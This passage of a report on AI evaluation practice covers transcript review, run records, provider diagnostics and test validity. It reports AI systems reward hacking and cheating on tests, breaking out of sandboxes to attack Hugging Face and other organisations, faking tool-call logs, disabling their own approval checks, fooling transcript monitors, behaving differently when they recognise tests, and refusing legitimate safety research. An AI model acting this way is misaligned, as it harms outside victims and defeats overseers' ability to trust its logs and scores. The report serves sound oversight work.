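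Detailed records can also show what the scoring missed. One mission required a hover of about ten seconds. All 110 simulated trials passed because the scoring program checked the altitude and the landing but not the time. The logs showed that only 26 hovers were within two seconds of the target time.

### When a success does not count

Reviewing the records can greatly change a headline result. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and removing those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

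METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. The range is too wide for any one of these figures to be much use on its own.

Even when the records show that a system cheated, the tester must still decide how to score the trial. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the system might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Leaving it out bases the estimate on the remaining tasks, which may not be typical. Counting it as a success credits the system with work it did not do. A testing body should probably choose its main scoring rule before it sees any results, then also publish the scores under the other rules.

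The problem extends beyond METR's tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Reviews can also reveal why a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found refusals and faults in tool use. A tester who reads only the successes will find only reasons to lower a score. A tester comparing two systems has to review both equally closely, or the one that gets less scrutiny will look better.

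### Finding the trials that a fault affected

Testers sometimes discover a fault months after a test and need to know which results it affected. Anthropic faced this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own past cyber tests for similar incidents.

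Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and identified all three incidents the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

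Saved transcripts made that speed possible, but the review was incomplete. Anthropic says in a later assessment that the AI system it used to search for relevant runs missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found those runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. Anthropic found no other cases of similar severity.

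If each run's record had included the network access the run actually had, Anthropic could have looked up the affected runs instead of searching for them. The tester would have to measure that access rather than copy it from the test plan, which specified "no internet access" for the affected runs.

A commentary in SC Media proposes that testers keep a dated record of every run for this purpose. It would contain:

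- the version of the harness or environment;
- the network access that was in force;
- the systems that the test was meant to target;
- the model and safeguard settings;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- a reference to the stored evidence.

A national body would also need to record the reasoning setting, the tools and the budget. The commentary says testers struggle to rebuild such a record afterwards because logs expire, the people who ran the test often don't manage the harness, and someone may have changed a setting without noting which runs used it. It also recommends that contracts require testers to warn every customer whose runs used a faulty setup, even if the fault was found in someone else's test.

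The drone study shows how a tester can check such a record. Ramos Silva and Burke compared the mission prompts printed in their paper with the first message in each of 1,975 saved transcripts. The text matched exactly in 1,874. The other 101 used the same wording with a different value filled in, and the researchers then documented the reasons.

Saved records also let a tester correct a scoring mistake without rerunning the trials. The drone researchers first required the drone to finish within 15 metres of its target, although one of their tools gave the models 20 metres as the limit for arrival. Applying the 20-metre limit to the stored positions turned three failures into passes.

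Other people need to be able to trust that nobody has edited the records after they were saved. The researchers calculated a hash of each trial's files as they saved them. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The hashes are more convincing if the tester deposits them with an outside organisation, because a tester who holds both the files and the hashes could change a file and replace its hash to match.

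### Watching a trial while it runs

Records can help testers stop a trial that is going wrong only if someone reads them while it is running. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which systems took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, three days after the activity began.

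UK AISI's general security monitoring used network telemetry to detect what the test's own procedures had missed, but this took about three days. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. It also stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It investigated the incident and found no resulting harm.

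When staff reviewed the runs, they also found that a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits in some runs. The institute says that this does not fully explain the behaviour, since some systems acted the same way when they had everything they needed.

UK AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, so that systems could download tools as a human attacker would. It now requires staff to justify that access each time instead of granting it by default. It also said it was building finer controls on network connections and monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and adding checks that each task can be solved within its limits. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

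The institute had resumed testing frontier models by 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The article also mentions an earlier American block on foreign testers' access to such models, so the July incident may not explain the whole interruption.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called for real-time oversight in response to the incidents, because detection after the event will not be enough. Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that this can work. Its new monitors, which block actions in real time, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in its incidents.

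But blocking changes what a test measures. If a monitor stops a system halfway through a simulated attack, the tester learns that the monitor works but not whether the system would have completed the attack. Strict limits on internet access may also make a system look less capable than it would be for an attacker. A body that uses live monitors should record every intervention and report those trials separately from ordinary failures, as with refusals.

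### Who reads the transcripts?

A full record is of little use unless someone reads it, and reading takes a long time. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* says that the institute's tests produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages. If a person needs half an hour for each one, reading the transcripts from the 2,000 trials in the earlier example would take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work, for every model tested.

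Reading a random sample is a good way to find common faults, and OpenAI's playbook calls for evaluators to review samples every time they run a test. But a random sample can easily miss rare faults. The three incidents in Anthropic's first review involved six runs out of 141,006, so someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, concluded that its staff could not feasibly read every transcript to look for cheating, so it built a tool that uses language models to review them. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* presents such tools as a way to find measurement problems on a large scale, especially as systems work on longer tasks.

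Automated reviewers save a lot of time even when they make many mistakes. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 trials involve cheating, and the reviewer catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest trials. It flags 134 trials, of which 36 are real cases, and a person can check all 134 in 67 hours. The other four cases are among the 1,866 trials it passed, and a person who reads 100 of these at random has about a 20% chance of finding at least one. To estimate how much a reviewer misses, a tester can mix in transcripts known to contain cheating and count how many the reviewer catches.

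A more worrying error occurs when the transcript itself misleads the reviewer. Anthropic tested newer monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. The monitors caught two of the three incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July, but missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5.

The monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated and it was doing no real harm. A log of network connections contains no such reasoning, so it is a good check on an automated reviewer's verdicts.

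### Storage, secrecy and hidden reasoning

The text of a trial takes up little space. At about four characters per token, a trial that uses 50 million tokens produces at most about 200 megabytes, so 2,000 such trials would fit on one ordinary disk. Full captures of network traffic and copies of the sandbox can take up much more. A tester might keep those only for trials that a reviewer flags, but it would then lack that evidence if a fault were found later in any other trial.

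Confidentiality is a harder problem. Transcripts of cyber tests may contain working attacks and, when something goes wrong, may identify the victims. Anthropic planned to release one lightly redacted transcript from its incidents but held back the rest to protect the organisations affected. An outside reviewer with private access is a reasonable substitute for publication. Anthropic's agreement with METR, initially for eight weeks, lets METR read transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information.

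The tester depends on the provider for access to a model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI says it supplies reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception or evaluation awareness, and that METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, have used them since GPT-5. Unless the law requires a provider to supply these traces, it can decide which testers get them and when.

Even complete reasoning traces are imperfect evidence of why a model acted. In July, Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they said. It had since rerun Mythos 5 from points in the saved transcript, with the evidence edited to make a simulation less plausible. The model mostly carried on as before and stopped only when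 the evidence was unambiguous.

Such an experiment needs the original model as well as the transcript. During the drone study, a provider withdrew a model the researchers had planned to include, so they had to use a preview version of another model instead. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore recommend that any set of tests meant for repeated use include at least one model that runs on the tester's own computers, where no provider can change or withdraw it.

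## What should providers have to report about their own systems?

Providers should have to report the exact configuration behind each score, how the score changes with the budget, how it changes when one setting changes, how much it varies over repeated trials, which failures they already know about, and what they change afterwards. Testers could measure some of this without help, but they would take much longer and might never try the settings that matter most.

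### What the provider knows and the tester doesn't

A provider sees its model develop over months, while outside testers have often seen only the last checkpoint before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo is preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this argument.

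The provider also knows which settings make its system perform best. For example, OpenAI reran ARC-AGI-3 with its own settings. It says it now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models.

Safeguards are harder still to judge from outside, because a tester who gets a refusal can't always tell whether the model refused or a hidden filter blocked the request. The setup around a model can also greatly affect its safety. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models break into computers outside their task. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) reports that, in preliminary experiments, the measured tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when a product's harness and standing instructions replaced the research setup. This is the developer's own figure from a single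 test, but an outsider who had tried only one of the two setups could have been badly wrong about the other.

Outside testers often lack the means to find such things out. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that these testers often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that METR, Apollo and CAISI face the same limits, so being a government body like CAISI does not solve the problem.

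Some companies have started to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had pledged.

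Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results of such access useful. The distinction in its title is a good reason to require diagnostics as well as access. A tester with a staff pass may be able to read every document a company has, but those documents won't show how the system performs at ten times its usual budget if nobody has run it that way. The terms of access also differ between companies, so two teams of testers may be unable to compare their findings.

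### Six items

1. The exact configuration. This has to include the computers that ran the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure settings alone can change coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. Small defaults belong in the record too, such as Claude Code's limit of 120 seconds per command.
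2. The score at several budgets, with the cost per success. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the provider should say so, because the result is then only a lower bound on what the system can do.
3. The change in score when one setting, tool or safeguard changes and everything else stays the same.
4. The spread over repeated trials, including how many tasks the system solved every time, sometimes and never.
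5. Known failures, such as false reports of success, cheating and needless refusals, along with how the provider scored them.
6. Notice of later changes. These include new versions, new defaults, new filters, the withdrawal of a model and corrections to published scores.

A correction to the safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 shows why the last item needs precise wording. Anthropic lowered the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 86.81% to 86.57% for a setup in which several copies of the model work together. An improved check had flagged 11 answers that the system reached in unintended ways, and only 8 were still correct when Anthropic reran those problems without the leaks. For setups with a single copy, Anthropic rechecked only the configuration with the best score. That is reasonable if readers care only about the best score, but it makes comparisons between configurations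 less reliable. A national body should require providers to recheck every configuration whose score they have published.

### A worked example

Here is a page of diagnostics, with invented numbers, for an imaginary system that repairs invoicing programs. The provider ran 100 tasks five times each in every configuration, so each score comes from 500 trials.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Model version of 1 March; harness 4.1; "high" reasoning; tools for reading, editing and running programs; compaction off; security filter on; 1 million tokens per trial |
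| Score against budget | 38% with 300,000 tokens, 50% with 1 million, 53% with 10 million |
| Change from the 50% baseline | Compaction on: +2 points. No tool for running programs: −19. Security filter off: +4. Plain command-line harness: −3 |
| Spread over five trials | 30 tasks solved every time, 42 sometimes, 28 never |
| Known failures | In 40 of the 250 failed trials, the system reported a successful repair. In 25, the filter blocked a harmless command |
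| Later changes | 14 April: harness 4.2 turns compaction on by default. Score at 1 million tokens is now 52% |

This page already shows a public office that it should not let the system work unsupervised, since the system solved only 30 of the 100 tasks every time, or remove the tool for running programs. As in the earlier design with 100 tasks and five trials each, a difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The loss of 19 points is therefore too large to be luck, but the effects of compaction and the plain harness could be.

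But the page misses something important because the provider changed only one setting at a time. Compaction adds 2 points and the larger budget adds 3, so a reader would expect both together to give 55%. Suppose the provider then tests them together:

| Budget | Compaction off | Compaction on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 50% | 52% |
| 10 million tokens | 53% | 74% |

The score is 74%, 19 points higher than expected. Compaction helps little in short trials because the history rarely fills up, and a large budget helps little without compaction because the system loses its early findings and repeats work. The notice of 14 April now looks misleading, because it reports a gain of 2 points when a customer who allows 10 million tokens gets 21. If the test had been about breaking into networks, readers of the same notice would have missed a large rise in a dangerous ability.

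An interaction is harder to measure than a single effect because its estimate combines the errors of four scores. The standard error here is 2.8 points, so the provider could easily miss an interaction of 4 or 5 points.

Testing every combination of settings quickly becomes too expensive. Seven on/off settings give 128 configurations. At 500 trials per configuration and $10 per trial, roughly what UK AISI's cyber trials cost, testing them all would cost $640,000. Changing one setting at a time needs 8 configurations and costs $40,000. Also changing each pair of settings together brings the total to 29 configurations and $145,000.

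A sensible rule would require the 8 and let the tester name a few pairs of settings that seem likely to interact. Each pair costs only $5,000 more, because the provider has already measured the other three cells of the table. This rule can still miss an effect that appears only when three settings are combined.

### What existing proposals cover

Three existing proposals could supply parts of such a form. OpenAI's playbook, which is addressed to outside evaluators, ends with a list of what their reports should contain. The Harness Card, from Zhang and colleagues, is for anyone who submits a score to a public test. It describes a harness in seven layers, including its tools, context handling and permissions. The portable specification from Gertler and colleagues, published in October 2026, is mainly for people who build or run harnesses. It uses eight components and also records how they change.

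| Diagnostic | OpenAI's list | Harness Card | Portable specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Harness only, in detail | Harness in detail, with the version of each model it runs |
| Score against budget | Tokens, attempts, time, cost and cost per success | Limits on time and steps, but no scores | Limits on time and resources, but no scores |
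| Effect of changing settings | An account of the harness choices, but no required comparisons | A separate grid of at least two models and two harnesses | None |
| Spread over trials | Number of attempts, but no measure of spread | None on the card | Outcome of each run, but no summary |
| Known failures | Cheating, refusals and other distortions, and their effect on the score | Whether anyone can audit failures afterwards | Outcome and saved files for each run |
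| Later changes | Changes of harness between evaluations | A new card with each submission | Changes between releases and during a run |

Providers should record changes during a run because some systems can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues describe a system that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each change might look harmless alone. Their specification therefore covers what the harness contained at release, which parts may change, the configuration at the start of a run, every important change during the run, and the final state.

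This would take new engineering. Gertler and colleagues filled in a sample entry for Claude Code from its public documentation and found that Claude Code does not produce any of the three records of individual runs by itself. Even if it did, a tester could not simply trust the records, because a system able to switch off an approval could leave that change out of the log. During the Hugging Face attack, systems shared ways of faking tool calls so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. Investigators found small fakes of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The specification therefore calls for a log that the system cannot edit, checked against independent observations.

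Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to a specific capability. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the document's recommendations include documenting configurations so that others can reproduce the result, reporting statistical uncertainty, and checking AI graders against human experts.

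Anthropic's most useful addition to the six items is its recommendation to measure both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A system that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests, but it would be useless to someone in a crisis. A provider that reports the effect of a safeguard should have to give both figures. It should also test long conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

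A national body could take the configuration and change records from the portable specification, the budget and failure items from OpenAI's list, and the grid from Zhang and colleagues. It would still have to decide which settings to vary, which budgets to set and how many trials to run. Otherwise, two providers could both report honestly and produce numbers that nobody can compare.

### Duties to report and duties to measure

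Current law contains many more duties to report than to measure in a standard way. The main exception is Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which calls for standardised protocols but defines them loosely.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must also give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Charnock and colleagues object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A provider and a tester could therefore disagree about whether it includes, say, a version of the model without safeguards.

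Other laws mostly require documentation. For high-risk systems, Article 11 and Annex IV of the AI Act require technical documentation that covers testing procedures and changes planned in advance, and Article 12 requires automatic logs. Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to document automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about people. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI Basic Act also contain transparency or reporting rules. Gertler and colleagues compare these laws and find that none prescribes a common record of the harness. Companies can describe their tests as required and still run different ones.

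From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. Such an audit could confirm that a company did what the law requires without measuring how much its systems' scores depend on test settings.

A government may not need a new law to get diagnostics. Taylor considers federal purchasing the fastest route and suggests starting with pilots in a few programmes. Gertler and colleagues think pressure is most likely to come from large buyers and public leaderboards. They point to the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which an American executive order turned into a formal process. That list is also incomplete, but it made software supply chains easier to audit. However, purchasing rules don't reach providers that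 don't want to sell to the government.

### Selective reporting

A provider that measures its own system can choose the numbers that look best to a particular reader. Customers want a high score, while a regulator worried about cyber attacks would be reassured by a low one. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies fail to draw out their models' full abilities when testing for dangerous capabilities, and share too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall is. Zhang and colleagues concede that disclosure alone may not stop a company from picking a harness that favours its product.

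The first defence is for the testing body to set the tasks, budgets, settings and number of trials in advance, and to require every result. The second is for it to check some of the results itself. Suppose a provider reports 30 scores and distorts 5 of them by 10 points each. If the testing body reruns 6 of the 30 at random, it has a 70% chance of including at least one distorted score. With 500 trials for each rerun, a 10-point gap would be obvious, but a 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. At $10 per trial, the six reruns would cost $30,000.

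Rerunning the same tasks won't reveal whether a provider has tuned its system to them, so some checks should use tasks the provider has never seen. These checks are less precise because the new tasks may be harder. With the between-task variance of 0.10 used earlier, the standard error of the difference rises from 2 points to about 5, so only a difference of about 10 points or more would be convincing.

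Both kinds of check require the provider to keep the tested version available. The body also needs a penalty for false figures, because a provider that risks only a correction has little reason to be careful.

### Trade secrets and misuse

A detailed description of a harness can reveal design choices that a company considers trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues suggest that the public version could leave out source code and private prompts, as long as the company keeps the originals and authorised checkers can match them to published hashes.

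Confidential filing has already worked on a small scale. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages missing from the public one. A national body could receive much more material confidentially, provided it publishes the scores and lists the fields it withholds. The body should also decide what stays secret. OpenAI's list applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and in a compulsory system companies could easily avoid reporting if they judged those concerns themselves.

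Misuse is a more serious worry, because instructions for getting the best from a system would also help an attacker. A reader of the invented page above would learn that the repairer does better without its security filter. In a cyber test, the provider might have to explain which prompts and tools made an attack succeed. Those details should go only to the tester and be kept in secure storage.

Much elicitation guidance is far less sensitive. OpenAI published the two settings that tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, and anyone can guess that a larger budget may help. Keeping all such guidance secret would do little to stop a capable attacker and would leave honest testers with scores that are too low.

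### Small providers

The cost of diagnostics depends heavily on the tasks. The 8 configurations in the example need 4,000 trials, which would cost $40,000 at $10 each, or $480 at the 12 cents each that Zhang and colleagues paid for their grid. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the Illinois threshold, $40,000 is less than 0.01% of revenue, but it could be a burden for a firm with five employees.

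A revenue threshold is easy to apply, but it measures a company's ability to pay rather than the danger of its model, and a small laboratory could release a very capable model. Every provider within the scheme could supply the exact configuration, known failures and notice of changes, since this requires little beyond careful record-keeping. The body could require the measurements from large providers, and from a smaller one only if the body's own tests find a dangerous ability in its model.

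Many small firms build products on another company's model. They can't report its version history or hidden filters, and they may not learn of a change until their product behaves differently. The model's developer should therefore have to give them its diagnostics and change notices, so that each firm would only have to measure what its own harness, tools and safeguards add.

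## Do test results predict how a system behaves in use?

Test results predict behaviour in use only when the test resembles that use in the ways that affect the system's behaviour. Repeating a test doesn't show whether it does, because a test can give the same wrong answer every time. A result is repeatable if another run under the same conditions gives nearly the same answer, and it has external validity if it also holds outside the test.

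Running more trials makes a test result more precise, but it doesn't correct for differences between the test and actual use. Suppose a system repairs 90% of invoicing programs in a test but only 85% in customers' offices, where the programs are messier. After 100 trials with 90 successes, the 95% interval runs from about 83% to 94%, which includes the 85% that customers get. After 10,000 trials with 9,000 successes, the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%. The estimate is still 5 points too high for customers' offices, and the interval no longer includes 85%.

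Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the test's settings.

### Developer access and the public product

Testers usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests directly to the model. Most people use a website or an app instead, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and features.

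Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, checked whether GPT-5.3 Instant gives the same results through OpenAI's API as through the ChatGPT website. They used 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. They ran each question three times in each of four conditions (API or website, with web search on or off) and collected 4,812 responses within one week.

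| Measure | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: correct answers | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench: correct answers | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| BBQ: questions whose three answers did not all match | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench: questions whose three answers did not all match | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

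Search lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by between 1.5 and 7.9 points, and the overall effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gap between the API and the ChatGPT website is smaller and less certain. Without search, it is significant on SafetyBench (p = 0.025) and just short of significance on BBQ (p = 0.062), before any correction for the number of comparisons. On SafetyBench, 85.9% of ChatGPT's answers were correct, compared with 88.5% of the API's. The paper describes ChatGPT's answers as roughly half as likely to be correct, but this confuses odds with probability.

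These figures also show how hard it is to imitate a product. ChatGPT with search on scores 84.4% on SafetyBench. Testing the API without search gives a result 4.1 points too high. Turning search on makes the test look more like the product, but gives a result 3.8 points too low. On BBQ, the same change cuts the error from 6.0 points to 1.9. A tester can't know in advance whether turning search on will bring the API result close to the product's, so some trials have to run in the product itself.

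Part of the disagreement between the API and the website is ordinary variation between runs. On SafetyBench without search, two answers to the same question differed 4.3% of the time when both came from the API, 8.2% when both came from the website, and 10.3% when one came from each. Across the four combinations of test and search setting, answers from different sources disagreed about 3 to 4 percentage points more often than the average for two answers from the same source. The route to the model therefore matters, but variation between runs accounts for much of the 10.3%.

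The API and the website differed far more in the sources they cited. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's answers and the website's. Some of this difference may be because searches return different pages each time. Even so, a tester who checks source quality through the API learns little about the sources ChatGPT's users see.

The model refused to answer only six times, on four BBQ questions that mentioned age, religion or race, and it usually answered the same question on another run. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again. That is a fair point about determined attackers, but six refusals to quiz questions are very weak evidence of how ChatGPT handles dangerous requests.

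The study covers one company's product, used without logging in, on single-turn questions. The researchers deliberately left the website's instructions and filters as they were, so they can't tell which of these caused the differences.

### A hundredfold drop

The gap between a test and a product can be much larger when a system acts instead of answering questions. One example is the hundredfold fall in break-ins that Gertler and colleagues cite, which OpenAI measured on ExploitGym. In this test, a system has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's models were attempting it when they attacked Hugging Face.

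In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI compares Codex's harness and standing instructions with the brief, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes the fall to the ChatGPT harness, as it does in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

A ratio doesn't show how common the behaviour is. A fall from 20% of trials to 0.2% is hundredfold, and so is a fall from 1% to 0.01%. At 0.2%, a company that ran 10,000 trials would still expect about 20 break-ins. A fall this large also takes many trials to establish. If the original rate is 20% and a tester sees no break-ins in 500 trials with the product's harness, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which is only a 33-fold fall. The tester would need about 1,500 trials without a break-in to show a hundredfold fall.

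The figure is also closely tied to ExploitGym. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the improvised message board the systems used to coordinate. Some systems also had reasoning budgets far above those in OpenAI's products, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. A model asked to repair an invoicing program has much less reason to leave its task, so a better harness may have much less misbehaviour to prevent.

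OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Codex's instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds. A firm that builds its own product on the same model with different instructions may get much less protection. Gertler and colleagues similarly warn against treating the result as a general safety multiplier.

A tester who used only the product's harness might have called the model safe, although the attack happened in a research setup without the product's protections. Testing only in the research setup would have greatly overstated the danger to ordinary customers. When a company runs a model in both setups, a national body needs results from both and should label each result with its setup. Another run, with the product's harness and the research instructions, would help separate the effect of the harness from that of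 the instructions.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour in tests differ from its behaviour in use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that searched for scoring files during tests and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it made such behaviour less common. This is better evidence of bias than a count of how often models mention tests, because it shows that the awareness changes their behaviour.

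Apollo Research (2026) describes a worst case in which a system that can deceive people and recognise tests appears harmless throughout its evaluation and behaves differently after release.

Thinking about the test can also make a system behave worse. During the Hugging Face attack, most of the systems had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. Many kept attacking because they had read that the scoring program would also check how they found the answer. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the extra break-ins did not raise their scores. A tester therefore can't correct for a system's awareness of the test by assuming that it behaves worse in real use.

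UK AISI has tried to measure and reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Their tasks included making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and each task gave the assistant chances to sabotage the work. A separate model simulated the users and the results of tool calls.

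The researchers found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few trials, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned a possible test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5's output never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so they can't tell whether it detected the test.

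Even where the reasoning is visible, mentioning a test is an imperfect measure of whether a model believes it is being tested. Models often mentioned that they might be in a test and later treated the situation as real. A model can presumably also suspect a test without mentioning it.

### What realistic tests can fix

Souly and colleagues made their tests more realistic by copying the tools and behaviour of Claude Code, which they worked out by intercepting its requests. They then took tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code, ran them in the test harness, and asked models to tell the test records from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

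The models could still recognise the sabotage tests, and their explanations often cited the sensitivity of the work and the high stakes. The researchers therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a tool result that looks fake, from suspicion caused by the task. Realistic tools and users reduce the first kind, but they don't make it normal to ask a model to retrain its own replacement.

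If a task that makes a model suspicious in a test also comes up in real use, the model would probably be just as suspicious there, so the test would still be a reasonable guide. The problem is greatest for dangerous tasks that nobody yet gives to models, which are often the ones a government most wants to test.

More trials do not remove this bias. Suppose a system breaks into outside computers in 5% of jobs that it thinks are real and 0.5% of jobs that it suspects are tests. If it suspects a test in 60% of trials, the measured rate is:

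0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.5% = 2.3%

Running ten times as many trials would make the estimate of 2.3% more precise, but it would still be below the 5% rate in real use. Discarding every trial in which the system mentions a test helps only a little. If the system mentions a test in half of the trials where it suspects one, the remaining trials give a rate of about 3.1%. A system that always recognised the test and behaved well when it did could pass any number of trials.

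Rewinding has a similar weakness. In the UK AISI tests, when the tested model became suspicious, the model playing the users could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may find a version in which the suspicion is harder to see, though they expect the effect to be minor with current models. They also report results for every version of the conversation, so readers can check for this kind of selection.

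One finding from the case study also appeared in real use. In the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the early Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they considered inappropriate. Sonnet 4.5 then refused a real request from the researchers to format text describing their test scenarios. It refused another real task until a researcher wrote a file explaining why the work mattered, and Opus 4.5 refused that task even with the file. These two cases are anecdotal, but they suggest that the refusals in the tests were not just a product of the simulation.

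It is much harder to confirm that a bad tendency is absent. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that Claude Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. Such conclusions depend on claims about reliability, and Redwood Research argues that two common kinds of evidence, capability tests and auditing games, support those claims only weakly. In an auditing game, investigators look for a flaw planted in a model. Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arose in training, so investigators who succeed at the game may still miss the latter.

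### Harm before release

A test of the final version before release also misses damage an AI model can do earlier, while the company is still training it or using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares such tests with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. It makes sense to test those products before they go on sale because they mainly endanger the people who use them.

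Apollo argues that a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late, and this is convincing in the Hugging Face case. According to OpenAI's timeline, a system left the first note on the message board during a training run on 12 May. Another gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and the attack on Hugging Face began in July. The model mainly responsible was for internal research and never meant for release, so a programme that tested only models about to be released would not have tested it.

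Checks during training might have picked up a warning sign. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to that model. However, someone would have needed to look for the trend at the time and have the authority to act on it. An internal team had noticed some of the message-board activity and internet access by late May.

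Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and can examine training, internal use and safety procedures as well as finished models. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, six of its people will spend four months there. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that they will check:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
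- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
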